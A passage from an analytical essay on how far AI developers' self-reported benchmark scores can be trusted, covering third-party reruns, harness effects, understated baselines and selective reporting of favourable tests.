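Epoch AI found no significant difference for any model and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Its check was too small to detect a slight bias, because a single model's gap had to be roughly 5 points to count as significant. One of the eight scores didn't come from the developer. Without it, the average gap is 1.1 points, and six of the seven reported scores are higher than Epoch's.

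Donahue's gap is larger and clearly one-sided. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the work, gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The direction is more convincing than the exact size. Donahue used language models to match the names of models and tests across three databases, and an audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models. SPAR's *How We Built This* also illustrates the average gap of 5.0 points with a pair it calls typical, though that pair differs by only 0.2 points.

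Many gaps between scores have innocent causes. In the dQwen3.5 comparison, two coding scores fell by about 13 points because the original developers had generated or processed the answers differently. The dQwen3.5 team reasonably wanted a single procedure for every model, but it was also comparing the other models with its own and had no incentive to find the settings that suited them best. The harness caused a far larger gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

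#### A low starting point

A developer can also report a model's final score correctly but exaggerate the effect of training by understating how good the model was before it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers reporting that reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning. They did not find the improvements, because the papers had given the models lower scores before this training than others had reported.

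Readers of technical reports often can't rule this out. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 reports on open-weight models, found that only eight reran the comparison models under one setup. Twenty-two copied at least some comparison scores from other reports, and only eight included any third-party test.

#### Accurate scores on favourable tests

A developer's choice of tests can mislead more than errors in its scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, it was about eight months behind. The model matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on three maths tests, but scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI is an American agency and built PortBench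 itself, so its choice of tests could also be biased, but this is less likely because it committed to them in advance.

CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced as "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks". According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed with Z.ai's other main claim, that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for coding.

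Chance alone can give a developer favourable results to report. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and the differences between their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer of one model reports only its best five results, the model will appear to lead by about 6 points on average, even though every number is correct. Milgrom analysed a seller who reports the most favourable facts to a buyer who can absorb only a few. The buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. Real customers can't correct for the selection as well, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran.

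It is also hard to predict which tests a developer will report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected 231 benchmarks that 11 developers had highlighted in 139 releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Some of this variation is harmless, because new tests keep replacing ones that have become too easy. The paper also looked at announcements, not system cards. Still, with so little overlap, a developer can leave out an unflattering test without anyone noticing.

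### Sound statements or advertising?

One view is that readers can usually believe large developers. These companies sell to customers who will try the product, other organizations can rerun many of their tests, and false statements can bring penalties. The reruns by Epoch AI and CAISI support this view. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* also supports it, comparing 49 models and finding a strong relationship between developers' coding claims and independent results. Differences in scores can often be explained without assuming dishonesty. Epoch AI points out elsewhere that every stage of running a test involves choices that can affect the result.

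Baack and colleagues take the opposite view, describing the benchmarks in announcements as "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) also notes that developers themselves report most frontier scores, and that independent checks arrive weeks or months later. The Decoder describes how the IQuest-Coder model attracted wide attention for its results before flaws in the testing became known. Many customers may already have chosen a model by the time a correction appears.

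The evidence supports one view on accuracy and the other on selective disclosure. Reputation and law discourage statements that someone can prove false, and the individual scores developers report seem to be mostly right to within a few points. But reputation and law do little to stop developers from omitting results, which they can do without saying anything false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if a model's card, usage policy and licence all had to agree. That might expose contradictions, but it wouldn't reveal a test missing from all three documents.

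Evidence about scores also supports training claims only indirectly, because a customer can discover that a score is wrong but has almost no way to discover that a developer did less accounting training than it implied. A detailed account of training doesn't remove this problem. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 came with one of the most detailed accounts of agentic training, yet its claims exceed the independent evidence by more than any other model's in LLM Stats' comparison. That figure comes from a single aggregator and may reflect different test settings, but it is a reason not to give a detailed account a ratio much above 4.

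OpenAI's statement about "targeted training for professional environments" is probably true, since OpenAI also described such training data in a legal document. But the statement should only slightly raise a company's estimate of how good Astra is at office work, because OpenAI could truthfully have said the same about a mediocre model.

The company can sometimes learn more from a missing score. If a developer reported an office test for its last model but drops it for the new one, customers know that the developer has the test, can run it cheaply and has been willing to publish the result. These are close to the conditions under which a missing score indicates a weak one. If developers dropped such a test 15% of the time after a clear improvement and 45% of the time otherwise (illustrative figures), its absence would lower the estimated probability of a clear improvement from 50% to 25%.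 Before lowering its estimate, the company should check that the old model hadn't already scored close to 100% and that nobody has found the test to be faulty.
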